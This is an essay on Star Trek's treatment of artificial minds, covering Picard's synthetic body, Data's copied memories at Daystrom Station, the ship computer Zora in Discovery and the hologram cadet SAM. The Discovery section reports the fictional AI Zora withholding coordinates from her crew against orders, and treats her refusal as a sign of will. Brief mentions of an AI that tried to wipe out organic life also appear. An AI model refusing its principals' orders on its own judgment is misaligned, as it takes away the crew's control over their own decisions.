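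Nobody asks Picard to show that he is sentient or that he is still himself, although his case raises a harder question of identity than Data's did. According to JoBlo, Chabon said that Picard's mind and consciousness are the same as before. Ex Astris Scientia considers the question unanswerable, since the new Picard would remember being the old one whether or not they were the same person. His friends and colleagues sensibly go on treating him as Picard, but this gives him, without any test, the standing that a court had denied to androids until somebody argued for it.

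Gizmodo Australia objects that bringing Picard back spoils the theme of sacrifice. Data has just argued in the same episode that life has value because it ends. Picard meets him in a simulation that runs on memories Data copied into B-4 before he died. Data asks Picard to shut it down after Picard wakes, because he wants to live, however briefly, knowing that his life is finite. Picard does so and sits with Data while he dies.

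Louvois had given Data the freedom to explore for himself what he was, and Data's request to die is his most serious use of that freedom. Picard accepts his word without asking an expert whether a copy of Data may make that decision. Chabon says that Brent Spiner, who plays Data, had asked the writers not to undo Data's death.

In the second season, which began in 2022, Soji represents synths at a diplomatic reception given by the Deltans, an alien people. Ex Astris Scientia's *Star Trek Picard (PIC) Season 2* doubts that she is a good choice, because she had been one step from destroying all life in the galaxy, and imagines her having to explain this to her hosts. But because she had the means to do it and chose not to, she can answer the fear of synths better than one who was never tempted. The scene also shows that the repeal had practical effects, since the Federation would have dismantled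 her three years earlier.

### The android at Daystrom Station

In the third-season episode "The Bounty", which aired on 23 March 2023 and is set in 2401, after the repeal, Riker, Worf and Raffi Musiker break into Daystrom Station, a secret Starfleet store for dangerous objects. While looking for whatever their enemies stole, they discover that the intelligence guarding the station is an android played by Spiner. DeCandido (2023), in *It's always life or death!*, reports that it contains what Data had downloaded into B-4, including the minds of Data, Lore, B-4 and Lal, and something of Altan Soong. Soong died before he could unite them, so the android switches between personalities.

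Starfleet controls the android. TrekNews quotes Musiker's explanation that Starfleet "co-opted" Soong's work after his death, and Women at Warp's *Picard Recap* says "appropriated". In a 1989 episode, Starfleet needed a hearing to find out whether it owned Data. Now it uses a being with his memories as a security system and keeps him among weapons and specimens. Picard's original corpse was kept there too, until the enemies Riker's team is chasing stole it. The team realises that the android himself is the inventory they need, and takes him away. They are old friends of his and are moved to see him, but nobody asks whether he agreed to guard the station or whether Starfleet had any right to use him.

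Starfleet may see only an unfinished project, since the personalities were at odds and none could speak for the whole. But such a mind needs a guardian, and Starfleet was both its guardian and its employer. Admiral Haftel was in the same position when he came for Lal. He meant to take her to a Daystrom annex, but she died before anyone settled the dispute. Thirty-five years later, Daystrom has a copy of her memories. DeCandido is disappointed that the other personalities surface and Lal does not. Ex Astris Scientia notes that by the episode "Surrender" only Data and Lore are struggling for control, and doubts that anything of Lal or B-4 is there.

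The struggle ends when La Forge removes the partition between the two brothers. Data lets Lore take his memories one by one, until Lore has absorbed everything that made up Data and becomes him. Ex Astris Scientia counts this as Data's third death and says it is hard to tell whether the android who emerges is the same person. Nobody mentions that the last Data to express a wish on the matter had asked to die. The new one seems glad to be alive, and a copy need not share an earlier copy's wishes, but Soong made the android without being able to ask any of the people inside it what they wanted.

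### Zora and the regulation against sentient ships

*Star Trek: Discovery* jumps to the 32nd century in its third season. The starship's computer, which has absorbed an ancient alien archive, gradually develops feelings and takes the name Zora. In "...But to Connect", which aired on 30 December 2021, Zora works out where the makers of a destructive anomaly come from. She refuses to give the crew the coordinates because she fears they will die if they go there.

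Starfleet sends an official, Kovich, to evaluate Zora. Its regulations forbid a fully sentient artificial intelligence to be part of a ship's systems, so if Zora is shown to be sentient, she could lose the ship, which is also her body and home. Any sign of sentience had counted in Data's favour. Paul Stamets, the engineer, is the most worried. He has fought an artificial intelligence that tried to wipe out organic life, and he does not see how a crew can depend on a ship that may refuse orders.

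Two of the younger people on board, Adira and Gray, then find a part of Zora that she did not know about. It contains images of the crew and resembles dreaming. Kovich takes it as evidence that she is a new form of life, which the regulation was not written to cover. Zora offers Stamets a way to destroy her if she becomes dangerous, and he decides he can trust her without it. She then joins Starfleet, accepts its chain of command and hands over the coordinates. Kovich had also been evaluating whether Stamets could keep serving with her.

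Kovich's answer leaves the regulation in force but means that it no longer applies to Zora. The next sentient computer would need its own evaluation, and might not have dreams to offer as evidence. Zora's protection also depends on her serving in Starfleet, as Data's did on the narrowest reading of Louvois's ruling. Enlisting settles the immediate dispute by obliging her to obey, yet her earlier refusal was one of the best signs that she had a will. Human officers accept the same obligation, which makes the bargain fairer, but they don't first have to offer a colleague the means to kill them.

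Gray himself has a synthetic body by this time. Earlier in the season, the ship's doctor moved his mind into it by a method named after Altan Soong, who had used it on Picard. The crew welcome him as the person they already knew, and no regulation restricts him. In the 32nd century, as in Picard's time, a mind that moves from a human body into an artificial one keeps its standing without the examination still required of a mind that began in a machine.

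### SAM at Starfleet Academy

*Starfleet Academy*, which began in January 2026, takes place in the same century and has a hologram among its cadets. SAM, short for Series Acclimation Mil, comes from Kasq, a world of holographic people, and is the first of them to enrol. One of her teachers is the Doctor from *Voyager*, still running after some eight hundred years. The tribunal in "Author, Author" gave him an author's rights without recognising him as a person. SAM is a cadet on the same terms as her organic classmates, and is unusual mostly because nobody at the Academy has met a Kasqian before.

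The ban of 2385 would not have applied to SAM. Ex Astris Scientia notes that holograms remained in use throughout it, and speculates that the Federation trusted them more because they depend on outside equipment that can be shut down. SAM has less to fear from Starfleet than Data or Lal did. Her difficulty is with her own people, holograms who made her to feel like a teenager and chose her purpose for her, which is to find out what organic beings are like. They have told her what she is for, whereas Data switched Lal off when she asked him that question.
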